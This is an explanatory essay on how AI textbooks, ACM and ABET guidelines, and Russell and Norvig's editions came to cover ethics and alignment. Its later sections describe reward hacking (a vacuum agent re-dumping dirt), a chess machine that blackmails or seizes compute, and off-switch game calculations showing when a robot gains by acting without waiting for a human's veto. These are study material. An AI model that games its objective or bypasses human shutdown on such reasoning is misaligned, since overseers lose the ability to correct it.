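# How AI textbooks, courses and accreditation rules came to include safety and ethics

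## What counts as a change in what AI students are taught

University courses in artificial intelligence (AI) teach students to build systems that search, plan, learn from data and make decisions. In the 1990s, a course or textbook typically covered the moral and social side of such systems in a few closing remarks. By 2026, textbooks had chapters on these issues, official lists of topics included them, and there were whole courses on fairness, on the alignment of AI systems with human values and on catastrophic risk. The size of this change depends on whether one looks at what textbooks contain, what lecturers teach or what students remember, and each needs separate evidence.

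### Four kinds of document

Although instructors can skip any chapter of a textbook, and its authors and publisher alone decide what goes in, it matters because instructors borrow its definitions and order of topics. Any later editions also leave a dated record of what its authors thought a beginner should know. The obvious example in AI is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used textbook in the field.

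A syllabus is an instructor's plan for one course in one term, usually with topics by week, readings and assignments. It comes closer than any other document to showing what is taught in class, but it binds only the instructor, who may well change it during the term.

Professional bodies publish curriculum guidelines to advise universities on what graduates should know by the end of a whole degree. The main series for computer science comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and its partners. A new edition appears roughly every decade and has readers worldwide, from research universities to community colleges, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*. The latest edition, CS2023, took three years and a task force of more than ninety people, according to ACM's *Executive Summary* (2024). Its basic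 unit is the core topic, something every graduate must know, and the task force estimates the classroom time these topics need in "core hours". ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) puts the total at 270 hours, compared with about 40 for a typical course. AI gets 12 of the 270, according to the table of hours in CS2023's *Body of Knowledge*. But departments face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, and ACM calls its advice on dividing topics into courses "suggestive, not prescriptive".

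Accreditation rules have force, within limits. An outside body reviews a degree programme against published criteria, certifies it if it passes, and reviews it again periodically. For computing degrees in the United States, that body is ABET, a federation of professional societies whose members write the criteria together. ABET's *What Is Accreditation?* explains that American universities seek accreditation voluntarily, while in other countries it may be compulsory or run by the government. ABET certifies programmes, not departments or individual graduates.

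A programme that applies for accreditation must meet all the general criteria and any that apply to its title. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), for example, sets extra rules for degrees called "data science". The criteria specify topics but let the university choose the courses, so a department can meet an ethics requirement through a general course on computing and society even if its AI course never covers ethics.

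### Recommended, taught and learned

*Curriculum Alignment Revisited* (Glatthorn, 1999) distinguishes eight kinds of curriculum, three of which are enough to describe AI degrees. The recommended curriculum is what official documents advise or require. The taught curriculum is what courses contain, and the learned curriculum is what students learn from them.

If a guideline lists algorithmic fairness as a core topic, it is part of the recommended curriculum. One instructor might schedule a lecture on it for the last week of term but never give it because the material on neural networks takes too long. At another university, the instructor might give the lecture but leave the topic off the exam, and by summer the students can't state a single fairness criterion. The topic is then part of the taught curriculum there but not the learned one. An instructor who follows the news may also teach something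 that no guideline lists.

The best measurements of this problem come from schools. TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, distinguishes between the intended, implemented and attained curriculum and collects data on all three. National officials report what pupils should have covered, teachers report what their pupils have covered, and the pupils sit a test. *Intended, Implemented, and Attained Mathematics and Science Curricula at the Eighth Grade* (Bakan Kalaycioglu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a significant part of the intended content never reached the classroom. Abstract topics, end-of-year content and material outside the high-stakes tests were among the most likely to be left out. A closing lecture on ethics in an AI course could easily fit all three descriptions, though evidence about fourteen-year-olds' mathematics only suggests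 where to look for gaps in a university. A gap is not always a failure, since some school systems give teachers wide autonomy and what they teach varies as a result.

No single study gives the whole picture for AI degrees. *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) is one study that compares what is recommended with what is taught. American computer science programmes had to include ethics to be accredited. Yet in an earlier survey of AI, machine learning and data science courses at 20 leading departments, only 12% of the technical courses mentioned an ethics-related topic in the syllabus or course description. Both can be true, because programmes may teach ethics in other courses.

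### The vocabulary

Much AI teaching starts from the rational agent, a system that chooses the actions it expects to do best by some measure of success. Let U(s) be a number for how good an outcome s is, and P(s | a) the probability of s if the agent takes action a. The agent picks the action with the largest sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over all outcomes. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes a broad trend in AI research towards modelling systems as rational agents, and work on the risks of advanced AI moved in the same direction in the 2000s.

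Suppose a clinic installs software that schedules appointments. The software's objective is what its developers build or train it to achieve, such as minimising patients' average wait. An objective may also be called a goal, a utility function (the U above), a reward (which a system learns to maximise by trial and error) or a loss (a measure of error that training reduces). The performance measure, a textbook term, is the outside standard by which people judge the agent's behaviour. The clinic might judge the software by the same average wait, in which case the objective and the performance measure are the same, or by something broader, such as how patients' health turns out.

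Putting ten-minute appointments ahead of hour-long ones lowers the average, so software that optimises it well will keep pushing complicated cases to the back of the queue. The software works as written, but its developers gave it a misspecified objective, one that leaves out something the clinic cares about. Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want or value, and the scheduler is a small example. Burden defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which could be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. That definition leaves open whose values should count, and the clinic's managers, doctors and patients may well disagree.

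AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause serious harm, through accident, misuse or loss of control, and how to prevent it. One part of the field, "existential safety", which is Burden's subject, covers only risks at least comparable in moral weight to human extinction. AI ethics is the study of moral questions about AI, including privacy, accountability, fairness and effects on work and society. In machine learning, fairness means both the question of whether a system treats people or groups unjustly and the formal criteria researchers have proposed for judging this. For a system that schedules clinic patients, one criterion might compare average waits between two neighbourhoods, while another might compare them only among patients with the same condition. If one neighbourhood has more patients with complicated conditions, the scheduler can meet the second criterion and fail the first.

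### Why one can arrive without the other

AI safety and AI ethics developed largely separately, though the clinic's software could come up in a lecture on either. Burden traces the concern with advanced AI to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later brought the concern to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the concern into a research agenda for machine learning, with problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers intended.

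AI ethics and AI safety have different roots. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, and describes its focus as harm from systems already in use. To explain the same failure, a safety researcher will often look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher will often look for the institutions and data that carried an old inequality into the system.

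Roytburg and Miller also measured the separation between safety and ethics research. They gathered the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of those papers matched keywords from both lists. They then mapped co-authorship among authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. However, 51% of those authors had matched both keyword lists somewhere in their work. The study leaves out preprints. It also covers research rather than teaching, so it can't show that courses cover only one field, though it can explain why a course might.

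A rise in "ethics" content is weak evidence that students are taught about alignment. Garrett and colleagues examined 31 courses devoted to AI ethics and found bias, a category that included fairness, in 87% of the syllabi. The category "future of AI", which included superintelligence, appeared in 26%. Some courses covered existential threats under philosophy instead, so 26% isn't an exact measure of safety teaching, but bias clearly got more emphasis. Official rules can have the same imbalance. ABET's data science criteria require "algorithmic fairness" by name but have no equivalent item on alignment. In principle, a course could just as easily cover reward hacking and human oversight without ever comparing error rates between groups.

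### From 1968 to 2026

ACM published its first computer science guideline in 1968 and revised it in Curriculum 78. The IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, joined for the 1991 edition, and ACM's *Introduction to CS2023* lists further editions in 2001, 2008 and 2013. Russell and Norvig's textbook first appeared in 1995 and reached its fourth edition in 2020. CS2023 was the first edition of the guidelines that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence helped to write. It renamed the subject area "Intelligent Systems" as "Artificial Intelligence" and placed ethics material in most other areas of the curriculum. In October 2025 ABET released proposed criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning for comment. CSAB, the ABET member society that leads on these criteria, published the revised text in *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026). The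 text requires "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" and does not name alignment. An ABET commission approved it in July 2026. CSAB (2026) listed the final vote for 6 November 2026 and said the criteria would apply from fall 2027 if they passed. A further proposal would add responsible use of AI to the required topics of every accredited computing programme, and CSAB expects final action on it in fall 2027.

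### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successive editions of textbooks | What authors added, cut or redefined, and when | Which chapters instructors assign |
| Guidelines and accreditation criteria | What professional bodies advise or require | How much time a given course spends on it |
| Surveys of syllabi | Which topics instructors announce | What they say in class, or how well |
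| Studies of students | Whether knowledge, attitudes or reasoning differ after teaching | Whether the difference lasts into working life, unless researchers follow students that far |
| Surveys of AI researchers | What people in the field believe | Whether their education gave them those beliefs |

Syllabi need the most careful handling because they look like a direct view of the classroom. Garrett and colleagues warn that their standalone courses probably over-represent instructors who are active on social media and comfortable sharing materials, and that their technical courses come from well-known departments. For some courses they had only a short description. An instructor may also raise ethics in class even if the syllabus omits it. Larger collections help with the sampling problem. Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, worked through 3,395 publicly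 accessible syllabi. But a large collection can still obscure how much time each course spends on ethics. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026) identified 83 American computing courses with AI ethics content, and most gave it one or two sessions. A tally of courses that "include ethics" would count those the same as courses that spend a full term on it.

Studies of students come closest to measuring the learned curriculum, but a questionnaire given in the last week of a course shows only what students can repeat at that point. ABET requires accredited programmes to assess whether students attain the stated outcomes, which include making informed judgments based on legal and ethical principles. Its criteria prescribe no common test, so results are hard to compare between programmes.

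Surveys of researchers are the least direct evidence of what students are taught. Someone who answered a questionnaire about alignment in 2023 may have taken an AI course in 1998, read a different textbook from other respondents, and formed an opinion from a podcast the year before the survey.

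## How one textbook changed over four editions

A student who took an AI course in 1998 may well have used the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google. The 932-page book came out in 1995, and new editions followed in 2003, 2010 and 2020. Over those 25 years, Russell and Norvig moved their main warning about AI from the back of the book to its first chapter. Their view of objectives also changed, but less abruptly, since the 1995 edition already warned about giving a machine the wrong objective.

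These changes are worth following closely because the book is so widely used. Russell and Norvig wrote in the preface to the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* that more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first, and the preface to the third edition put the number at over 1,000 schools. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, gave a figure of 1,200 universities in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), and the author's note in Russell's later book *Human Compatible* gave more than 1,300. All these totals come from the book's authors, a publisher or an admirer of the book.

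### The agent and its score

Russell and Norvig built all four editions around the intelligent agent, which the prefaces of 2003 and 2010 both call the book's "main unifying theme." Both prefaces define AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions. An agent is anything that turns what it has perceived so far into a next action, whether it plays chess or drives a car. Most of the book describes ways to build the function that chooses that action.

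Chapter 26 of the 2003 edition, *Philosophical Foundations*, describes AI as the search for the best agent program on a given machine. It adds, half jokingly, that this makes AI possible by definition, because a computer with k bits of storage can hold exactly 2^k programs, and one need only test them all and keep the best. Even 100 bits would require about 10^30 tests, but the larger problem is that the definition assumes a measure of success, without which "best" has no meaning.

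In chapter 2 of the 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig asked how to judge an agent that vacuums a floor, and suggested measuring the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that a clever agent could earn a good score by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up. By 2003 the warning was in the main text in its best-known form, in which the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again. Russell and Norvig proposed scoring the floor itself, for example with one point for each clean square at each time step. As a general rule, they advised designers to measure what they want to happen in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave. They kept the example in later editions.

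A small example shows how much depends on the measure. Two agents each have eight steps on a floor of two squares, with one unit of dirt on each square. One agent cleans the first square, moves to the second, cleans it and then stays still. The other stays on the first square and alternates between cleaning it and dumping the dirt back.

| Measure | Agent that cleans and stops | Agent that dumps and re-cleans |
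| --- | --- | --- |
| Units of dirt cleaned up | 2 | 4 |
| Clean squares, added up over eight steps | 14 | 4 |

The dumping agent scores twice as high as the other agent on the first measure and much lower on the second. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and an agent that maximises the first measure *should* dump the dirt.

The book included the idea of a misspecified objective from the beginning, and from 2003 the idea was in a chapter that almost any course would cover. But the example is mild. The designer sees the mess, writes a better measure and restarts the machine, and the worst result is a dirty floor. A student could reasonably conclude that choosing a measure takes care and that a careful engineer will get it right.

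### Closing questions in 1995 and 2003

The 1995 edition also raised a much bigger worry in a closing section, after all the technical material, called "What If We Do Succeed?" In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell said the section came about because everyone in the field was trying to match or surpass human intelligence and no one was thinking about what would happen if they succeeded. He called it "a little equivocal", because it presented both loss of control and a golden age as possible and was meant to be optimistic. In *Defining Intelligence*, he remembered the section's outlook as "fairly balanced". Both accounts are recollections from decades later, but they agree with each other.

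The second edition added a section on ethics, which the preface lists last among the most notable changes. Section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence", starts on page 960, after 13 pages on whether machines can act intelligently or really think. Those pages cover the Turing test, the argument that Gödel's incompleteness theorem puts human minds beyond any machine, and the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

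Russell and Norvig open the chapter by saying that most AI researchers don't care whether a program's intelligence is real or simulated, as long as the program works, but that all of them should be concerned with the ethical implications of their work. Oddly, they then spend most of the chapter on whether the intelligence is real.

Section 26.3 itself begins with a strong claim. If AI is likely to do more harm than good, researchers have a moral responsibility to redirect their work. The authors compare AI with the internal combustion engine, which brought air pollution, and with nuclear fission, which brought Chernobyl. They then list six problems that seem new to AI:

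- People might lose their jobs to automation.
- They might have too much leisure time, or too little.
- They might stop feeling unique.
- They might lose some of their privacy rights.
- Nobody might be accountable for what AI systems do.
- Success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

On jobs, the book notes that AI programs handle credit card applications, charge approvals and fraud detection, and that one could say they have displaced thousands of workers. It argues that those jobs wouldn't exist without the programs, because human labour would make each transaction too expensive. The book's list of harms covers both systems already in use and much more capable ones, subjects that researchers later split between AI ethics and AI safety. It doesn't mention unequal treatment of different groups, which now dominates courses on AI ethics.

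### The third edition's longest risk

The third edition went on sale in 2009 and is usually dated 2010. It keeps the title of section 26.3 and five of its six risks, but replaces the fourth, on privacy, with the risk that people might use AI systems "toward undesirable ends". According to MIRI, each of the first five risks gets one or two paragraphs, while the sixth, the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages.

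In those pages Russell and Norvig ask whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software, and give three ways it might be. A system may be wrong about the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack that kills billions. A system may have the wrong utility function. Or learning may lead a system to behave in ways nobody intended, which they consider the most serious case and the only one unique to AI. They introduce this case with I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

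Their example of a wrong utility function has far worse consequences than the vacuum cleaner example. Suppose designers want a system to minimise human suffering, so they have it maximise −(S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + ...), where S_t is the amount of suffering in year t. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so every year with people in it adds a negative number, while a year without people adds zero. The total is therefore highest if the system ends the human race as soon as possible. As in chapter 2, the designers wrote down a quantity that sounded right but is maximised by an outcome they would hate, and in this case no one would be left to correct the formula.

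The textbook then discusses Yudkowsky's work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with a desire not to harm humans. He holds that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while accepting that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. The textbook argues that a fixed utility function would not work because moral views change. A very powerful agent built in 1800 with the morals of its day would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote from women. But if the utility function can change, a machine might notice that people think it acceptable to kill insects partly because insect brains are so primitive, and conclude that it may kill humans for the same reason.

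Russell and Norvig described this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested parties produce a good result, and they wrote of a system of "checks and balances". One commenter on *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 blog post that welcomed the coverage, was fairly sure that Yudkowsky had never located the challenge in mechanism design. Another replied that the paragraph made sense as an introduction for students. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig stated the problem clearly but only sketched what to do about it.

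The textbook supports its argument with two more examples. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, suggested that even a harmless-looking chess program could endanger society. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, imagined a program that takes over all the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis. The textbook concludes that any program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its task is simple.

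In one sentence of the introductory chapter (page 27), Russell and Norvig also say that guaranteeing Friendly AI is a concern and refer the reader to chapter 26. In the acknowledgements, they thank Yudkowsky and Omohundro, among many others, for helpful comments. They estimate in the preface that about 20% of the book is brand new. Their list of major changes there includes new material on planning, probability, machine learning and web search, but nothing on ethics or risk. Judging by that list, they did not yet regard the extra pages on risk as a change in how to teach AI.

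### Chapter 1 of the fourth edition

The preface to the 2020 edition keeps the intelligent agent as the book's theme but drops the earlier editions' assumption that human designers supply the objective and the system simply maximises it. Instead, the system may be uncertain what the people it works for really want, and has to learn it.

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* uses a self-driving car to introduce the value alignment problem within its first few pages, in section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines". Russell and Norvig use the name "standard model" for the practice of building machines that optimise a fixed objective supplied by people. It suits chess or finding the shortest path on a map, they write, because such tasks come with an objective built in. A self-driving car has no such built-in objective. It should reach its destination safely, but any trip carries some risk of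 injury, so a car that put safety strictly first would stay in the garage. Its designers must therefore decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake to avoid shaking its passenger.

They also explain why the field could tolerate the problem for so long. For most of its history, AI ran in laboratories and simulators, where a designer could reset the system, fix the objective and try again, as with the vacuum cleaner. This approach stops working once systems act in the real world. They add that the more intelligent the system is, the worse the consequences of a wrong objective will be.

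The 2010 edition reported Omohundro's hypothesis about a dangerous chess program in its second-last chapter. By 2020, Russell and Norvig were making the argument themselves in the first chapter. They write that a chess machine able to reason and act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make noise while the opponent is thinking, or seize extra computing power. In their view, this behavior would not be insane, because it follows logically from making victory the machine's only objective.

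Section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI", discusses machines more intelligent than people. Russell and Norvig compare humanity's position with that of gorillas, who share an ancestor with humans and now have almost no control over their own future. They quote a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. But they argue that because people will design these machines, a loss of control would be a design failure. They illustrate how the design could go wrong with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and regretted it when he touched his food and his family. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave the same warning in 1960, when he wrote that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Russell and Norvig propose giving machines no definite purpose and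 designing them to pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain exactly what those are. Later chapters give some of the mathematics.

The September 2020 blog post that published these passages argued that the third edition had raised the alignment problem in a survey of various scholars' views, whereas in the fourth Russell and Norvig speak for themselves. That is true of the third edition's treatment of Yudkowsky and Omohundro but a little unfair to the edition as a whole, because Russell and Norvig had already given the missile defence and suffering examples in their own voice. The bigger change is that in 2020 they concluded that the standard model itself was probably "not the right model in the long run", whereas in 2010 they had warned that writing a good utility function was hard.

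The technical chapters changed less. *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that almost all of its technical material reflects the standard model, because almost all AI research had taken place within that model. A student who reads chapter 1 and then works through search, planning and reinforcement learning will mostly solve problems with a fixed objective.

Near the end of the book, the fourth edition renamed the chapter "Philosophical Foundations" to "Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI" and made its section on ethics much longer. It dropped the old closing section, which by 2010 was titled "What If AI Does Succeed?". Pearson's catalogue page for the international version, the Global Edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, advertises new sections on privacy, fairness, the future of work and safe AI. The page dates this version to 13 May 2021 and, as of February 2026, did not mention a fifth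 edition.

### Counting the pages

The tables of contents give a rough measure of the last of these changes. In the third edition, section 26.3 takes up six pages, starting on page 1034, with the next section starting on page 1040. The same subtraction works for the Global Edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, whose table of contents lists entries from page 19 to page 1073.

| Subject | Third edition (2010) | Fourth edition, Global (2021) |
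| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether machines can act intelligently, or the limits of AI | 6 pages (26.1) | 3 pages (28.1) |
| Whether machines can really think | 8 pages (26.2) | 2 pages (28.2) |
| Ethics | 6 pages (26.3) | 19 pages (28.3) |
| What happens if AI succeeds | 2 pages (27.4) | No section |
| Risks and benefits, in chapter 1 | No section | 3 pages (1.5) |
| Unknown preferences | No section | 4 pages (15.7) |
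| Total, without the first two rows | 8 of 1,052 (0.8%) | 26 of 1,055 (2.5%) |

The share roughly tripled but is still less than 3% of the book. In the philosophy chapter, the 2010 edition had 14 pages on whether machines can be intelligent or think and six on ethics, while the Global Edition has five pages on machine intelligence and thought and 19 on ethics. The combined total grew only from 20 pages to 24, so much of the room for ethics came from cutting material on the Turing test, the Chinese room and related topics.

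These counts are crude. The contents list only each section's starting page, so any figure could be off by about a page, and the two editions differ in layout. The choice of sections matters more. The count misses Section 1.1.5, which may be the book's most important passage on alignment, because the contents don't list it separately. Adding the sections on learning objectives from people's behaviour (three pages) and on humans and robots (seven) would bring the total to 36 pages, or 3.4%. Leaving out "Unknown preferences" as ordinary decision theory would bring it down to 22 pages, or 2.1%. The share at least doubled whichever of these sections are counted.

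Chapter numbers can also be misleading, because the US and Global versions of the fourth edition order their chapters differently. The chapter that introduces uncertain objectives is 16 in the US version and 15 in the Global one, where chapter 16 covers sequential decisions. The ethics chapter is 27 in the US version and 28 in the Global one.

Position probably matters more than length for what students read. In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig estimate that each of the 27 chapters needs about a week of lectures, so the whole book takes two semesters, and they suggest that one-semester courses use a selection of chapters. An instructor who taught a chapter a week from chapter 1 would get about halfway through the book in a 14-week term. The ethics section was in chapter 26, after 98% of the text. Section 1.5 of the Global Edition starts on the 31st page of the text, where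 an instructor would have to make an effort to skip it. But a student can read the first chapter in the first week of term and never need it again, and the 19 pages on ethics are still near the end.

### Russell's change of mind

Russell explained the difference between the third and fourth editions to the Future of Life Institute. He said that by 2010 the idea that people could lose control of AI was fairly widespread, at least outside the AI community, and he named Omohundro and Yudkowsky among those who worried about it. He and Norvig therefore included "a little bit more of that viewpoint". Around 2013, it struck him that the field had been thinking about AI in the wrong way altogether.

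According to Russell, AI researchers had copied their definition of machine intelligence from a view of human intelligence. A person is intelligent if their actions achieve their goals, so a machine should be intelligent if its actions achieve its goals. Machines have no goals of their own, so people must supply them as reward functions, cost functions or logical statements. This works while machines are stupid, because people can reset one that has the wrong objective. If a machine were more intelligent than people, a wrong objective would set up a kind of chess match that humanity would lose. Russell also argued that economics, control theory, operations research and statistics share this flaw. It is more disputed whether the definition kept AI researchers from seeing the problem.

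Russell gives the example of asking someone to fetch coffee. The person asking doesn't mean that the other should kill for it, empty a bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert. Both understand that the coffee is a small part of what the person asking wants from life. For a machine in the standard model, getting the coffee is the only objective. Russell would have the machine treat the request as evidence about a much larger set of preferences, most of them unknown.

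The editions partly support his timeline. The first chapter changed after 2013 in the direction he describes, and MIRI records that he organised a panel on the impact of AI at IJCAI, a major AI conference, in 2013. But the vacuum cleaner and the machine that ends suffering were already in his textbook, so he knew about misspecified objectives before that year. He seems to have changed his mind about how general the problem was, and about whether a careful designer could solve it by writing a better objective. The third edition remained current for another seven years, so students kept learning from a book whose framework Russell already thought was wrong.

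The account also comes only from Russell, one of the textbook's two authors, who gave it while promoting another book that argues for his solution. By then he had helped develop some of the methods that the fourth edition presents as alternatives to the standard model, and he directs a research centre at Berkeley devoted to "human-compatible" AI. The new first chapter is therefore good evidence of what one influential author came to believe, but weaker evidence that others who teach AI had come to agree with him.

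## What the fourth edition teaches about uncertain objectives

In their first chapter, Russell and Norvig call for machines that pursue people's objectives without being certain what those objectives are. Three later chapters of the US version contain the mathematics. Chapter 16 covers decisions under unknown preferences. Chapter 18 covers assistance games, in which a person and a machine share an objective that only the person knows. Chapter 22 covers ways to infer preferences from behaviour. Much of this comes from research by Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley, and some of it has drawn detailed criticism.

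### When uncertainty about the objective matters

Suppose a robot has to bring a visitor a drink. It estimates a 70% chance that she prefers coffee and a 30% chance that she prefers tea. The right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing, so coffee is worth 7 on average and tea 3, and the robot should bring coffee. A robot that was certain coffee was worth 7 and tea 3 would also bring coffee. In this case the uncertainty doesn't change the choice, so a designer can replace it with an average.

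Averaging stops working if the robot can learn more. Asking the visitor might annoy her slightly, which subtracts 1, but the robot would then always bring the right drink, for a total of 9. The uncertain robot should therefore ask, while the robot with fixed values has no reason to, since no answer could change the value it assigns to coffee. More generally, Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that averaging is valid only when no further evidence about the objective can arrive. He bases his alternative on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

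### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and works out which reward the person seems to be pursuing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a person who needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. A robot could estimate θ in four steps:

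1. Start with a set of possible rewards. Here every value of θ gives one, and the robot treats them all as equally likely.
2. Assume something about how the person's choices depend on her reward. The simplest assumption is that she always does what is best for her.
3. Watch her and update the probabilities. She can make two items, and she makes two staples, so θ must be below 0.5.
4. Act on the average of what is left, which is 0.25. The robot can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. On this estimate 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so it makes staples.

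The robot's inference depends heavily on step 2. Many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and if the person made staples by mistake, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers often assume instead that people are "noisily rational", meaning they are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in using this method alone. The first is that a robot that copied the reward it inferred from someone's mornings would try to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the *person's* reward. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person goes about her business while the robot watches. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare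 beans are.

### The assistance game

The same researchers therefore made the person a player. At the start of the game, θ is chosen at random, and only the person sees it. At each step, both players see the state of the world and choose an action. They share a reward, which depends on θ, and each sees what the other did. The robot then revises its probabilities for θ before the next step. Because the reward is shared, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, although nobody has programmed teaching or learning as a goal.

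The office supplies example shows how this changes behaviour. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) posted, Russell values two staples at $1.02 to her and one item of each kind at $1.00, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. But the robot would then make 90 more staples, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Her first choice is worth two cents less, but she ends up $4.08 better off because it gives the robot clearer information about her preferences.

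But the robot has to read the message correctly. With the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that expected her to do so only at 0.5 would misjudge how much she had told it about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair reduces to a known type of planning problem, with θ as the hidden part of the world. This problem is easier to solve than a general game of this kind, but still hard. The reduction also assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can program people to follow a strategy.

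### The off switch

Chapter 16 uses an even simpler game. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would do better by leaving the switch alone. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

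In the textbook's version, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a busy woman called Harriet. Russell's *Human Compatible* puts numbers on a similar hotel booking, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through them. The robot believes that the booking's value to her lies anywhere between −40 and +60, with every value equally likely. There is a 40% chance that the value is negative, in which case it averages −20, and a 60% chance that it is positive, in which case it averages +30. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

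- Acting at once: 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 30 = +10
- Waiting for her decision: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18

Waiting is better because Harriet vetoes exactly the bookings she would dislike. The gain of 8 is the average loss that her veto prevents (0.4 × 20), so the robot doesn't need a separate rule about respecting the switch.

If the robot is certain that the booking is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth +10, so waiting gains nothing. The gain also shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. Neth moves the range to between −10 and +90, which makes acting worth 40 and waiting 40.5.

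### People who make mistakes

So far Harriet has always known what she wants and said so correctly. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability e. She lets a good booking through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is now worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 30 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 18 − 26e.

The value of waiting falls below +10 once e exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31, so with the original range the robot should wait even for someone who is wrong three times in ten. With Neth's range, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41e, and an error rate of just over 1% is enough to make the robot book without asking.

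| Robot's belief about the value | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which acting wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between −40 and +60 | +10 | +18 | About 31% |
| Between −10 and +90 | +40 | +40.5 | About 1.2% |
| Between +5 and +15 | +10 | +10 | 0% |
| Exactly +10 | +10 | +10 | 0% |

The third row shows that Russell and Norvig overstate the result in chapter 1 when they claim that a machine gains from leaving its off switch alone if and only if it is unsure what people want. The robot in that row is unsure, but it gains nothing by waiting because it has ruled out any harm. The gain depends on whether the robot thinks its action might be bad for the person.

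Assuming a constant error rate may underrate people, who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability that the person allows an action of value u at 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10 in the original hotel example, Harriet is wrong about 14% of the time, mostly about bookings that hardly matter to her. Waiting is still worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if the same number of errors were spread evenly across all bookings.

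A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child should not be given an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar allowance by defining good shutdown behaviour relative to particular circumstances. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

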